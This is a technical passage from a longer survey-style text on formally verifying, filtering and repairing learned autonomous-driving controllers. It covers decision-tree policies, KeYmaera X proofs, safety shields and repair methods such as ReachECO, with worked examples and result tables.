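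$$\begin{aligned}\text{braking:}\quad & v_{t+1}=v_t-5, && g_{t+1}=g_t-v_t+2.5,\\ \text{not braking:}\quad & v_{t+1}=v_t, && g_{t+1}=g_t-v_t,\end{aligned}$$

with $v_0=10$ and $g_0>10$. The run ends when the closing speed reaches zero. A crash, $C$, means that $g_t\le 0$ at some point.

Suppose the tree brakes whenever the gap is below 15 m. Z3 can then return $g_0=16$ as a counterexample. At 16 m the car does not brake, so one second later the gap is 6 m. It then brakes, but it needs $10^2/(2\times5)=10$ m to bring the closing speed to zero, so it crashes. The same happens from every starting gap between 15 and 20 m.

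If the tree's braking threshold is 25 m instead, there is no counterexample. From a starting gap between 10 and 25 m, the car brakes at once and has the 10 m it needs. From a larger gap, it gets 10 m closer each second until the gap is below 25 m, which leaves at least 15 m.

Z3 has to check only a single step, because an invariant extends this argument to runs of any length. The invariant is $g>v^2/10$, which means that the gap is longer than the distance needed to stop closing. Braking for a second reduces both sides by $v-2.5$, so the condition stays true. The car leaves the brakes off only when the gap is at least 25 m. A second later the gap is still at least 15 m, and the right-hand side is never more than 10, so the condition holds in this case too.

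Any threshold above 20 m would be safe. A threshold of 19.9 m would fail for only about one in a hundred of the larger starting gaps, so a short series of tests could easily miss the fault, as happened with the toy Pong tree.

### What the overtaking proof assumes

The 25 m rule is safe only if the car ahead keeps its speed. In the first section's example, the two cars also closed at 10 m/s, but the follower needed a gap of more than 50 m in case the leader braked fully. The rule can also fail if the road limits braking. If braking reduces the closing speed at only 3 m/s², the car needs about 17 m, and it may have only 15 m.

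The overtaking proof has similar limits. Plinge and colleagues proved safety for linearised dynamics, in which simple linear rules replace the real motion. The intelligent driver model is not linear, so the proof and the crash tests cover different versions of the traffic. The chapter does not give the linear rules, the permitted starting states or the number of time steps the proof covers. They also say that this kind of check is possible only where somebody can write a usable mathematical description of the scenario.

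The researchers also chose the policy's inputs by hand. The printed tree uses only five numbers, none of which identifies a lane: the distances and relative speeds of the two other cars, and the agent's own speed. On one path, the agent accelerates if neither car is much faster than its own, the nearer one is behind it or less than 43 m ahead, and the farther one is behind it. Plinge and colleagues explain that the agent has presumably already moved to the left lane by then, so its own lane is clear. That is a reasonable guess for this scenario, but on another road the same five numbers could describe a situation where another car is directly in front of the agent.

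If the farther car is ahead, the agent moves left, and Plinge and colleagues say it can then "expect the other vehicles to cooperate". The drivers who forced their way into other lanes in Yan and colleagues' tests would not cooperate. A reader can at least find the assumption of cooperation in the tree, which would be very hard to do in the original network.

SafeVIPER does not contradict the 2022 survey's observation, because only one of the three cars on the road learns and the other two follow fixed rules. In 2024, Plinge and colleagues still listed the extension to several learning vehicles as future work.

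### Trees trained directly

Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, train the tree directly through trial and error instead of having it copy a neural network. Ordinary decision trees are hard to train this way because a yes-or-no question has no gradient. A tiny change in the threshold usually leaves the action the same but occasionally changes it completely.

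Older methods replace each question with a soft one that sends the decision partly down both branches. It combines all measurements $x$ with weights $w$ and gives the share of the "yes" branch as

$$y=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(w\cdot x-b)}} .$$

Such a tree can be trained with gradients, but it is hard to read. After training, these methods therefore keep only the measurement with the largest weight in each question and make the answer a strict yes or no. This conversion can greatly change the tree's behavior. On a lane-keeping task, one soft tree scored 465 before conversion and −43,526 after.

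Paleja and colleagues' Interpretable Continuous Control Trees convert the soft tree to a strict one at every step of training. With weights of 2 and 1, measurements of 2 and 3, and $b=1$, the tree keeps only the first measurement, which has the larger weight. It then takes the "yes" branch because $2\times2-1=3$ is positive. This test is equivalent to checking whether the first measurement exceeds 0.5. The car acts on the strict decision, so the reward always comes from the same readable tree that will later drive, but the update uses the gradient of the soft version.

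Each leaf contains a small formula instead of a fixed action. It might calculate the acceleration from the gap and the speed. The designer limits how many measurements a formula may use.

The table shows average rewards on four driving tasks, each with five random seeds. In lane keeping, the policy steers along a curving lane. In the other three tasks, it controls one car to keep the traffic around it flowing smoothly. The copied trees are trained with DAgger to imitate the large network.

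| Task | Copied tree, fixed actions | Direct tree, fixed actions | Direct tree, two-input formulas | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 395 | 374 | 459 | 478 |
| Single-lane ring | 121.5 | 120.5 | 121.9 | 121.7 |
| Multi-lane ring | 1,249 | 1,272 | 1,280 | 1,012 |
| Figure of eight | 1,114 | 1,004 | 1,089 | 1,104 |

The trees with formulas beat or nearly matched the large network, using 125 to 205 parameters compared with about 70,000 to 83,000. But when both kinds of tree had fixed actions in their leaves, the copied trees scored higher on three of the four tasks. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from the formulas, which copied trees could also use.

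Paleja and colleagues also report that their trees beat neural networks by 33 per cent on the multi-lane ring. That is roughly the margin over the average of three networks, one of which had only 221 parameters and did badly. The trees beat the best of the three by about 3 per cent.

These scores measure reward and do not establish safety. The trees should suit the kind of proof described above, because a linear formula in each leaf keeps the conditions linear when the cars' motion is also linear.

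### Trees that explain a safety filter

A third option lets the network drive and makes only its safety filter readable. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) starts from a filter calculated from a model of the traffic. For each state and action, the filter gives the lowest probability of a later violation that the car can achieve after taking that action. It blocks actions for which this probability is above a chosen limit.

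The filter is a large table of states and permitted actions, which people cannot read. Rieder and colleagues explain it with three levels of trees:

- The first tree sorts states into four categories. In safe states every action is allowed, and in critical states only some are. In dangerous states every action exceeds the limit, although no violation has happened yet. In unsafe states it has.
- A second tree shows which actions the filter allows in the current kind of critical or dangerous state, and under what conditions.
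- If somebody asks why an action is blocked, a third tree shows the likeliest ways in which it leads to a violation, even if the car takes the safest available action at every later step.

On a simulated highway, the filter had to keep a distance of 20 m with no risk allowed. With this limit, dangerous states are those described as not recoverable in the first section. The table compares the size of the filter with the number of nodes in the trees.

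| Highway | Entries in the filter | One tree for everything | First tree | Second tree (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speeds | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, agent can change speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speeds | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, agent can change speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |

Splitting the explanation into levels hardly helps when speeds are fixed, because a single tree is already small, but it helps a lot when the agent can change speed. Even then, some trees can be much larger than the average. On the two-lane road, one of the second-level trees has 81 nodes.

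The trees' small sizes also depend on questions the researchers supplied, such as how much distance would remain if the car accelerated now. They say that in the hardest case, another hand-written question about special situations would shrink the first tree drastically. They measured readability by the number of nodes and have not yet tested the explanations on people.

Unlike a tree copied from a network, the first tree puts every state of the model in the right category. But it does not show why the network prefers one permitted action to another, and it is only as accurate as the traffic model. On the three-lane road with changeable speeds, the filtered agent crashed a few times during training, which Rieder and colleagues attribute to inaccuracies in that model. An exact explanation of the filter reproduces such errors, and a reader would need to know how the cars really move to notice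 them.

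## Proving or filtering a highway controller trained in a simulator

Researchers can also check a trained network directly, without first copying it into a tree. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) does this for highway driving, in response to a challenge from the ABZ conference on formal methods. The organisers supplied a written specification of the driving task and agents trained for it in highway-env, an open-source traffic simulator. Prebet and colleagues proved a condition under which a car never hits the one ahead. They used this condition to filter a network's actions and to search the network for unsafe decisions.

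### A condition that holds for the whole trip

The model contains two cars, the agent's and one other, on one straight lane. Neither reverses or exceeds a speed limit, and the other car may change its acceleration at any moment within its physical limits. The agent makes decisions at intervals that may vary but never exceed $T$ seconds. Its brakes always deliver a deceleration of at least $b$, while the other car may brake as hard as $B$, which is at least as large as $b$.

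Let the agent be behind, at position $x_e$ and speed $v_e$, with the other car at $x_o$ and $v_o$, and let $L$ be the length of a car. The invariant compares the places where the two cars would stop if both braked now:

$$x_e+\frac{v_e^2}{2b}+L\;<\;x_o+\frac{v_o^2}{2B}.$$

For the two cars in the first section, which travel at 30 and 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², this again gives a minimum gap of 50 m.

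The agent can always keep this condition true by braking. Its stopping point moves at the rate $v_e(1+a_e/b)$, where $a_e$ is its acceleration. This rate is never positive when the agent brakes at $b$ or harder. The other car's stopping point moves at $v_o(1+a_o/B)$, which is never negative because that car cannot brake harder than $B$. The distance between the two stopping points therefore cannot shrink while the agent brakes at $b$ or harder.

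Holding speed or accelerating uses up some of that distance before the next decision. Suppose the agent chooses an acceleration $a$ of zero or more, keeps it for $T$ seconds and then brakes. With $d$ for the gap between the bumpers, the choice is safe if

$$\frac{v_e^2}{2b}+\Big(1+\frac{a}{b}\Big)\Big(v_eT+\frac{aT^2}{2}\Big)\;<\;d+\frac{v_o^2}{2B}.$$

In the example, with one second between decisions, the agent may hold its speed if the gap is above 80 m and accelerate at 5 m/s² if the gap is above 115 m. It has to brake if the gap is between 50 and 80 m.

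Every permitted action leads to a state where the invariant still holds, so an argument about one decision covers a trip of any length. Prebet and colleagues wrote this in differential dynamic logic, a language for proofs about programs that control continuous motion:

$$\text{start}\;\rightarrow\;[(\text{control};\,\text{motion})^{*}]\ \text{no collision}.$$

The star stands for any number of repetitions, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". KeYmaera X, a program that checks such proofs, took about 15 seconds on this one. The proof holds for any values of the braking rates, reaction time and speed limit. A mirrored proof covers the case where the agent is in front and has to be able to accelerate away from a car closing in behind it.

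The proof excludes starting states in which a crash is already unavoidable. On a real motorway, a driver who cuts in can create such a state mid-trip, but the model does not include lane changes.

### One condition, three uses

A tool called ModelPlex turns the proof into a formula that takes the current state and the chosen action and returns true or false. The simplest way to use the formula is to monitor the network and override it when the formula returns false. Suppose the gap in the example is 100 m, and the network gives accelerating a probability of 0.5, holding speed 0.3 and braking 0.2. The monitor rejects the most probable action, accelerating, and a fallback controller brakes. This works with any policy, since the monitor needs only the traffic state and the chosen action. But the car brakes even though holding speed, the network's second choice, was also safe.

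Justified Speculative Control instead uses the permitted action that the network rates most probable, so here the car would hold its speed. It requires a policy that ranks a list of actions. The two methods correspond to the replacement and masking described earlier for training filters.

Neither method can guarantee safety if the cars move differently from the model. Justified Speculative Control normally tests for this and restricts the network only while the traffic behaves as modelled. In highway-env, the differences were so common that this test would have switched the filter off in most states. Prebet and colleagues therefore checked only whether the current state satisfied the invariant. They also had to relax the limits on speed, because the simulator occasionally produced speeds outside the permitted range, which would have stopped the filter from working.

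The third use is to verify the network before it drives. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, showed how to transfer a proof like this one to a particular network. A verifier searches for a state $s$ that satisfies the invariant but in which the network's action $g(s)$ is not permitted:

$$\text{invariant}(s)\;\wedge\;\neg\,\text{permitted}(s,g(s)).$$

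If there is no such state, the original proof covers the network, and it can drive without a filter. This also helps when there is no obvious fallback.

Verification requires access to the network's weights, and the computing time grows exponentially with the network's size. Most verifiers also accept only linear conditions, whereas stopping distances contain squared speeds. Teuber and colleagues' verifier, NCubeV, can handle such terms for networks made of ReLU neurons, which output either a weighted sum or zero. When verification fails, NCubeV can list every region of states in which the network chooses a forbidden action. The designer still has to correct these faults or add a filter.

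### Thousands of crashes after a perfect test

Prebet and colleagues trained a network with two layers of 256 neurons and tested it on 1,000 trips that started in states satisfying the invariant. They repeated the test with a front car that makes an emergency stop and an agent that can brake only at the guaranteed minimum rate. The table gives the average rewards and crash rates from their slides.

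| Traffic | Network alone | With monitor | Restricted to best permitted action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator's default | 17.63 (0%) | 16.72 (0%) | 17.63 (0%) |
| Front car brakes hard | 5.44 (99.6%) | 16.47 (0%) | 16.47 (0%) |

In default traffic, restricting the network did not reduce the reward, while the monitor's automatic braking reduced it by about 5 per cent. When the front car braked hard, the network alone crashed on 996 of 1,000 trips, although it had not crashed in default traffic. Both filters prevented all of these crashes.

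NCubeV searched the same network for 3.6 hours and found 14,917 regions of states in which the network chose a forbidden action. Such an action does not always cause a crash, because the proof allows for the worst the front car could do. Prebet and colleagues therefore started simulations from examples in these regions. They found 538 crashes in default traffic, all of which braking would have prevented, and 3,593 when the front car made an emergency stop.

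The simulator provided little incentive for the network to learn this. Its other cars follow the intelligent driver model, which was developed to study congestion, and they rarely brake hard, so a policy that follows too closely loses almost no reward. The simulator also always gave the agent full braking power, although the specification allows weaker brakes, and it seemed to start trips from only a small part of the permitted states. Even in default traffic, the verifier found starting states that led to crashes and that the 1,000 test trips had missed.

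Prebet and colleagues trained a second network differently, starting at least 80 per cent of trips in states that satisfied the invariant. At each decision step, a car had a 15 per cent chance of beginning an emergency stop, so only about one trip in five would have gone ten steps without one. They also reduced the network to two layers of 16 neurons to make it easier to verify. It had no crashes in 1,000 trips with a braking front car, and its average reward was 16.08. Some of this improvement may come from better brakes, since the agent could now always brake at 5 m/s².

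Verification took 1.9 hours and found 11,059 faulty regions. Simulations started from these regions produced 4,852 crashes in default traffic and 8,713 with a braking front car. These counts are higher than the first network's, but they do not show that the second network drives worse, because its search covered many more situations, with up to five cars in a scene instead of two. They are also not crash rates, because every simulation started near a known fault. The crashes do show that adding emergency stops to training was not enough to make the network safe.

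In 181 of the default cases and 40 of the braking cases, the car crashed in the simulator even when it braked at once, which seemed to contradict the proof. These crashes happened because the simulator moves cars in small time steps instead of continuously. If a program moves a car for a tenth of a second at its speed from the start of the step, a car that brakes from 30 m/s at 5 m/s² stops after 91.5 m instead of 90 m. The car ahead, braking from 20 m/s, travels only 1 m too far, so the gap ends up half a metre too short. With shorter steps, the crashes that occurred despite immediate braking disappeared, but nearly all the crashes caused by the network remained.

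### When "brake" makes the car accelerate

Prebet and colleagues had to train their own networks because the supplied agents used different actions from those in the specification. In the specification, "brake" slows the car unless it has already stopped. In the supplied configuration, it only lowers a target speed by one step, and a separate controller then brings the car to that speed. If the car is driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, "brake" lowers the target to 15 m/s and the car accelerates. Prebet and colleagues point out that "faster" can also make the car brake, if the new target is still below its current speed.

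The Farama Foundation documents these actions as changes of target speed, so this behaviour is not a bug in highway-env. The simulator also offers direct control of acceleration. The error was to combine one of these settings with a specification that describes the other. Prebet and colleagues found it by inspecting the agents by hand before they ran the verifier.

The formula permits "brake" in every state that satisfies the invariant, because braking is safe in the model. A network that always chose "brake" would therefore pass verification, even though the car could still speed up towards the car ahead in the supplied simulator. The proof covers only the action's effect in the model, so somebody has to check separately that the car's software produces that effect.

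Training can hide such a gap, and the agent can also learn to exploit it. An agent trained in the supplied configuration learns what its actions do there, so it may use "brake" to accelerate gently when this earns more reward. Its driving would look normal in the simulator. If the same network then controlled a car whose "brake" command really brakes, the car would brake in the situations where the agent had learned to accelerate. The gap in braking power can be exploited similarly, because an agent that has always had full brakes can earn more reward by following at a distance that is safe only with full brakes.

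Prebet and colleagues conclude that highway-env in its present form is not a reliable basis for training safe car controllers. They also acknowledge that the simulator is not always at fault. They could have kept the supplied actions and written a different model, but they changed the actions because the specification supported their reading. Many projects have no such specification to guide the choice.

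### Traffic further ahead

The network observes up to four other cars, but the proof covers only one. This matters because a car that hits something stops much faster than its brakes allow. Suppose the front car is travelling at 20 m/s and needs 40 m to stop. If it runs into a stationary car after 10 m, the agent loses 30 m of the stopping distance that the invariant assumes.

Prebet and colleagues excluded this by assuming that each car further ahead is faster than the one behind it, so the car in front of the agent can avoid the next one by braking. The assumption leaves out the tail of a traffic jam, where the cars further ahead are usually slower, so even a successful verification would not have covered this common cause of emergency braking. A designer could instead try to prove that every car in the queue keeps a safe distance, but this would require an assumption about how the other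 drivers behave.

### A filter around the supplied agents

Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues, in *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, left the supplied agents unchanged and put a filter around them. The filter selects "slower" if the gap is shorter than a stopping-distance formula requires. The formula assumes that the agent accelerates fully until its next decision. In the earlier example, it requires a gap of 115 m whatever action the agent chooses, although holding speed is already safe above 80 m.

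The agents crashed in 210 of 400 runs of up to 100 seconds without the filter, and in one of 800 with it. However, 200 of the 210 crashes came from agents that the organisers had trained to collide. The ordinary agents crashed in 10 of 200 runs without the filter, all on a three-lane road, and never crashed with it.

The one remaining crash happened because the agent observes only the four closest cars in front. These were all in other lanes, so the nearest car in the agent's own lane became visible only during overtaking. With one second between decisions, the filter reacted too late. When Bombarda and colleagues halved this interval, the problem did not recur in 100 runs. They also note that the required distance can exceed the agent's 200 m observation range. In both situations, the filter can fail even with a correct formula because it has no data about the car it should keep away from.

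The strictest version of the filter always assumed that the agent was at top speed and the car ahead was stationary. With this version, an ordinary agent on a single lane covered only 80 m in 100 seconds, compared with 970 m without a filter. The filter slowed the car until no other vehicle was in view and then switched off, and the agent itself stopped the car. Another version also made the agent speed up when the gap was large. With that version, the agent covered 1,440 m, but the filter overrode 40 per cent of its actions.

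Bombarda and colleagues had also used a model checker to prove that their filter selects "slower" whenever the gap is too short, but this does not prove that the car slows down. The evidence for that comes from the test runs, which cover only traffic that the simulator produces.

### Filters that estimate unknown parameters

All these filters need numbers such as the guaranteed braking rate. A designer who doesn't know the braking rate has to assume a low one, which makes the car overly cautious. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) leaves such numbers as unknowns in the proof, and the filter narrows their possible values while it runs.

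One of their examples is a train that has to stop before a fixed point. When the controller requests an acceleration $u$, the train actually accelerates at $\theta u+\varphi$, where $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are unknown. The proof uses a lower and an upper bound on $\theta$ and an upper bound on $\varphi$. The guaranteed braking rate depends only on the lower bound $\underline\theta$ and on $\bar\varphi$, the upper bound on $\varphi$. If the strongest braking command is $B$, the train is certain to brake at

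$$\underline\theta B-\bar\varphi .$$

Suppose $B$ is 8 m/s² and $\bar\varphi$ is zero. If the lower bound on $\theta$ is 0.5, the filter must be designed for braking at 4 m/s², and a train at 30 m/s needs 112.5 m to stop. If measurements later raise the bound to 0.9, the distance falls to 62.5 m. The designer has to prove that better bounds can only widen the permitted range, so that new information never turns a safe state into an unsafe one.

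Measurements are noisy, so each new bound has some probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. Averaging $n$ independent measurements of the same quantity reduces the necessary safety margin by a factor of $\sqrt n$. If the quantity varies along the route, as the slope of a track does, distant measurements are less informative, and the filter must widen the bound in proportion to the distance. A separate policy can learn which measurements to combine.

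The filter subtracts each $\varepsilon$ from a fixed safety budget. When the budget is used up, the filter stops updating its bounds. The whole run is safe with probability at least one minus the original budget. The safety budget is therefore a chance constraint, not a cost budget. In most experiments, the budget was one in ten million per episode, which adds up to at most one in a thousand over 10,000 episodes.

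The guarantee would fail if the learner could pick favourable measurements. Suppose each measurement gives a bound that has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. If the learner took 100 measurements and kept only the most favourable bound, that bound would be wrong about 63 per cent of the time. Feng and colleagues therefore withhold the measured values from the policy when it selects which measurements to use, and they prevent it from reusing a measurement in a later decision.

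The experiments tested the method on trains, a robot that has to find a bridge at night, and one aircraft avoiding another. The table shows average rewards after training, with three random seeds per entry, and the average number of crashes the unfiltered agent had during training. The two tests on varied tracks differ in how quickly the slope can change relative to how noisy the measurements are.

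| Task | No filter | Adaptive filter | Fixed filter | Training crashes without filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
| Varied tracks, less noise | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
| Varied tracks, more noise | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94 |
| Robot and bridge | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| Aircraft | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

Neither filter allowed a crash. In every task, the adaptive filter recovered more than half of the reward lost by using the fixed filter, and in the last two it recovered nearly all of it. The robot could not learn its task with the fixed filter, which never let it cross a river without knowing where the bridge was. Filtering added less than 15 per cent to the training time. The designer's work is harder to automate, although KeYmaera X proved 27 of the 32 required statements with little or no help. An experienced user could prove each of the others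 in under an hour.

None of the tasks involves road traffic. Like the filter that Hadjiloizou and colleagues tested on a drone, this filter is better suited to measurable quantities such as road grip than to the behaviour of other drivers. In the aircraft task, the other pilot either follows the collision-avoidance rules or is treated as an adversary, and the agent may manoeuvre less sharply once it has identified a cooperative pilot. This works if the pilot's type does not change during the encounter.

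The method also cannot correct a model of the wrong form. The train model allows for weak brakes but assumes that $\theta$ is positive, so that a stronger braking command always produces stronger braking. This assumption fails in the supplied highway-env configuration, where the effect of "brake" depends on the car's speed and current target. More measurements would not fix this, because they would only improve the filter's estimates of two numbers in a model that does not fit the car.

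## Repairing a driving policy after training

Prebet and colleagues' verifier listed 14,917 regions in which their network chose a forbidden action, but it could not correct them. Retraining the whole network might remove these faults and create others. Two methods published in November 2026 instead keep the trained policy and change its actions only where they are unsafe. Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, repaired a planner for simulated city traffic. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, repaired much smaller controllers that they could also verify.

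### Returning to states the policy can handle

Guan and Li start from the feasible set $\mathcal F_\pi$ of the original policy $\pi$, which contains the states in which the policy would stay safe forever if it kept driving. Outside this set, the policy will eventually crash or leave the road, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Guan and Li call a state outside the set recoverable if other actions would bring the car safely back into it, a narrower meaning than in the first section. In one of their examples, a car on a slip road could stay safe under a different policy but cannot get back into $\mathcal F_\pi$. The method does not try to repair the policy in unrecoverable states, so it has to learn only how to return to $\mathcal F_\pi$, not a complete driving policy.

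The edited policy is

$$\pi_r(s)=\pi(s)+g(s)\,\delta(s).$$

The original network $\pi$ stays frozen, and a second network learns the correction $\delta$. The gate $g$ is 1 in recoverable states and 0 everywhere else. When $g$ is 0, the car drives exactly as before. In the city planner, $\pi(s)$ is a planned path, and $\delta$ shifts it lengthwise and sideways at four points over the next two seconds.

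To find $\mathcal F_\pi$, the method first counts every state without a violation as feasible, then repeatedly removes states from which $\pi$ leads to an unsafe or removed state. This is the backward calculation from the first section, except that it considers only the action $\pi$ would take. A second function measures how quickly the car can return:

$$G(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s\in\mathcal F_\pi,\\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is unsafe},\\ \beta\,\max_a G(f(s,a)) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

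Here $f(s,a)$ is the next state and $\beta$ is a number below 1. A state one step from $\mathcal F_\pi$ has the value $\beta$, a state two steps away has $\beta^2$, and a state with no safe way back has 0. Choosing the action with the highest $G$ therefore returns the car safely in the fewest steps. Guan and Li prove that this edited policy keeps the car safe as long as every disturbance leaves it in a feasible or recoverable state.

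The proof assumes that the program knows both sets exactly and can predict the next state with certainty, including what other drivers do. In the city planner, neural networks estimate feasibility and $G$ instead. The feasibility network learns from simulated drives. All states in a drive count as feasible if it ends without a failure; otherwise, all states up to the failure count as infeasible. The gate opens when estimated feasibility is below 0.3 and estimated $G$ is at least 0.1, and it closes when estimated feasibility exceeds 0.9. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in training, even a return that takes 200 steps has a value of 0.13, so an estimate below 0.1 mostly reflects a low chance of returning at all.

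### Results in city traffic

Guan and Li tested the planner on 1,708 scenes from nuPlan, including many rare and hazardous ones, but not on a real car. They count a scene as unsafe if the car collides or leaves the drivable area, and do not report a separate collision rate. For comparison, they retrained all the planner's weights with ordinary reinforcement learning.

| Policy | Unsafe scenes repaired (of 244) | Safe scenes made unsafe (of 1,464) | Unsafe scenes in total |
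|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 244 (14.3%) |
| Edited | 117 | 13 | 140 (8.2%) |
| Fully retrained | 111 | 593 | 726 (42.5%) |

Guan and Li report a 48 per cent reduction in safety incidents, but this figure covers only the repaired scenes. The reduction is 43 per cent when the 13 new failures are included.

The retrained policy is a weak baseline. Both methods trained only on scenes where the original policy had failed, so the retrained network had no examples of the good driving it was supposed to keep. Mixing in such examples would probably have prevented some of its 593 new failures. Guan and Li also did not compare their method with a conventional safety filter, which would also leave the network unchanged.

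On scenes that were already safe, editing changed the average scores for risk, comfort, efficiency and compliance by less than half a point out of 100. Guan and Li do not report these scores for the 244 originally unsafe scenes, where the correction was active about 39 per cent of the time. In their worked example, the original policy slows for a red light and collides with a car entering from the side. The edited policy speeds up in three short bursts, from 7.3 to 8.2 m/s, and passes the other car with a gap of 53 cm. Without either of the first two bursts, it would have crashed. The other car follows its recorded path and cannot react, so the example does not show what would happen if its driver also sped up or braked. Training rewards only a fast return to the feasible set, not a wider gap.

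### From a failed proof to a patch

Kresse and colleagues' method, ReachECO, works on controllers that round each measurement to one of a fixed number of intervals. This divides the state space into boxes, called cells, with one action in each, much as a decision tree does. The controllers still learn by ordinary reinforcement learning. ReachECO then alternates between verification and repair:

1. Starting from boxes that cover all permitted starting states, it calculates a set containing every state the system could reach by the next decision, and every state it could pass through on the way.
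2. If this set includes an unsafe state, ReachECO has found a possible counterexample in the form of a whole box of states. It looks for another action that would be safe for every state in the box.
3. If no action works, it goes back one decision and searches there for actions that keep the system safe up to and including the step where the violation occurred. It also records regions in which every available action leads to failure.
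4. A constraint solver then picks one action per cell that satisfies all the repairs found so far, while staying close to the original policy. If two repairs need different actions in the same cell, ReachECO goes further back to find a repair that avoids the conflict.
5. It patches these cells and resumes verification from the earliest step the change could affect.

The faulty braking rule from the discussion of SafeVIPER shows why the repair must go back to an earlier decision. A car closes on another at 10 m/s, brakes only when the gap is below 15 m, and needs 10 m to stop closing. Suppose one cell covers gaps from 15 to 20 m. The car does not brake there, so one second later the gap is between 5 and 10 m, and no action can prevent a crash. Braking one decision earlier would have prevented it, so changing the action in this one cell is enough to make every starting gap above 10 m safe.

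The loop can end in three ways. If the set of reachable states stops growing, it forms an invariant, and the controller is safe forever. If ReachECO reaches a chosen number of steps first, the controller is safe for that long. If it cannot find a repair, it returns "unknown". The first two results are proofs that cover every permitted starting state, as long as the model includes everything the real system can do.

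Kresse and colleagues also prove that the loop must end. The numbers of cells and actions are finite, so there are finitely many possible controllers, and each repair rules out at least the one that just failed. If ReachECO tries every action, it is guaranteed to find a safe controller whenever there is one that its cautious calculations can confirm is safe. Trying every action usually takes too long, so the experiments used a shorter list of actions.

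Ordinary neural networks have no comparable guarantee. In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) studied the usual repair loop, which finds a counterexample, adjusts the weights to remove it and searches again. They proved that the loop ends for some simple models, such as linear regression, but can run forever on networks with unlimited input ranges. They could not determine whether it always ends when input ranges are limited, as they are in driving. In their experiments, however, the loop worked well.

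### Controllers small enough to verify

Kresse and colleagues tested ReachECO on three tasks: keeping a car from hitting the one ahead, docking a spacecraft without exceeding a speed limit that tightens as it approaches, and steering a car around two fixed obstacles. The cell counts for the first two tasks follow from the number of intervals per measurement.

| Task | Measurements | Cells | Cells changed | Unsafe test runs before repair | Time |
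|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following (5 controllers) | 2 | about 6,700 | 153 on average | 12–33% | 19 s on average |
| Docking (3 controllers) | 4 | about 690 million | 0, 5 and 3,309 | 0%, 0% and 24% | 15–65 min |
| Obstacles (1 controller) | 4 | 40,000 | 39 | 0% | 42 s |

ReachECO verified all nine controllers. For car following, the proof holds for any length of time, and the average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861 because the controllers no longer incurred the crash penalty. In the obstacle task, the original controller did not crash in 1,000 test runs, but verification failed at the third step. Test runs almost never reached some of the cells that ReachECO changed. The original controller may have been liable to rare crashes in these cells, or the calculation may have been too cautious.

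Retraining can also end in a proof, but it changes far more of the policy than ReachECO does. For car following, Kresse and colleagues set up two loops that retrained a controller on counterexamples from a verifier until the verifier found no more. Both loops required advance knowledge of the states from which a crash was unavoidable. One changed the action in 97 per cent of states and the other, which used a conventional network, in 48 per cent. ReachECO changed 8 per cent with the same knowledge and 13 per cent without it, and still produced a proof in the second case. A third retraining method, also without that knowledge, changed 41 per cent and left controllers that still crashed.

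The car-following task is much easier than real traffic. The car ahead never changes speed, and the controlled car can brake at up to 100 m/s², roughly nine times the maximum that Krasowski and colleagues assumed for their filter. At a closing speed of 30 m/s, the controlled car can match the lead car's speed while the gap shrinks by only 4.5 m, compared with 45 m if it braked at 10 m/s².

### A proof or better test results

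ReachECO provides a proof about the controller that will drive the car, but only for a simplified world. Guan and Li's method has better test results, but their theorem covers an ideal version with exact knowledge of both sets. The planner they tested uses estimates and still failed in 140 scenes.

The size of the problem largely explains this difference. Guan and Li's planner handles whole city scenes, which no grid of cells could cover. The car-following task divides each measurement into 82 intervals, which gives about 6,700 cells. A second car, with its own distance and speed, would raise that number to 45 million, and a third to 300 billion. ReachECO could handle the docking task because it examines only cells that the system can reach, but Kresse and colleagues still call scaling to more measurements the most important challenge ahead.

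### When a repair causes new faults

*Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the main risk of repair with a care robot that reaches a patient's bed in time from everywhere except the kitchen. Adjusting its network to fix the route from the kitchen may break the route from the living room, because the same weights control both. In some cases, no setting of the weights may work for every starting point.

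Their own repair algorithm divides the starting states into regions and verifies the policy in each one. It then makes random changes to the policy's weights to repair the failing regions one at a time, with a barrier against changes that would break a verified region. Every region that had passed verification before the repair also passed afterwards. The algorithm repaired 81.4 per cent of the failing regions for an underwater vehicle, but only 23.5 per cent for a simulated car that has to build up momentum to climb a hill.

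Guan and Li rely on the gate to prevent new failures. If it opened only outside the feasible set, no safe scene could become unsafe, so the 13 new failures must come from errors in the estimates. The gate opened in 5.8 per cent of the scenes that the original policy had completed safely, which amounts to about 85 false alarms. Where the gate stayed closed, the car drove as before, so all 13 failures must be among these 85 scenes. About 15 per cent of the false alarms therefore made a safe drive unsafe.

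Better estimates would reduce this risk. Boetius and Leue (2024) developed a method that repairs a policy together with its safety critic, a learned component that estimates danger much as Guan and Li's feasibility network does. The method therefore updates the estimates as the policy changes.

ReachECO's patches leave every other cell unchanged, but they can still cause new faults. If a patch makes the car brake earlier, the car reaches different states afterwards, and the unchanged part of the policy may handle those badly. ReachECO therefore has to verify the later steps again after each patch. Its final proof rules out new faults for all permitted starting states, but a car that starts elsewhere and passes through a patched cell could do worse than before.

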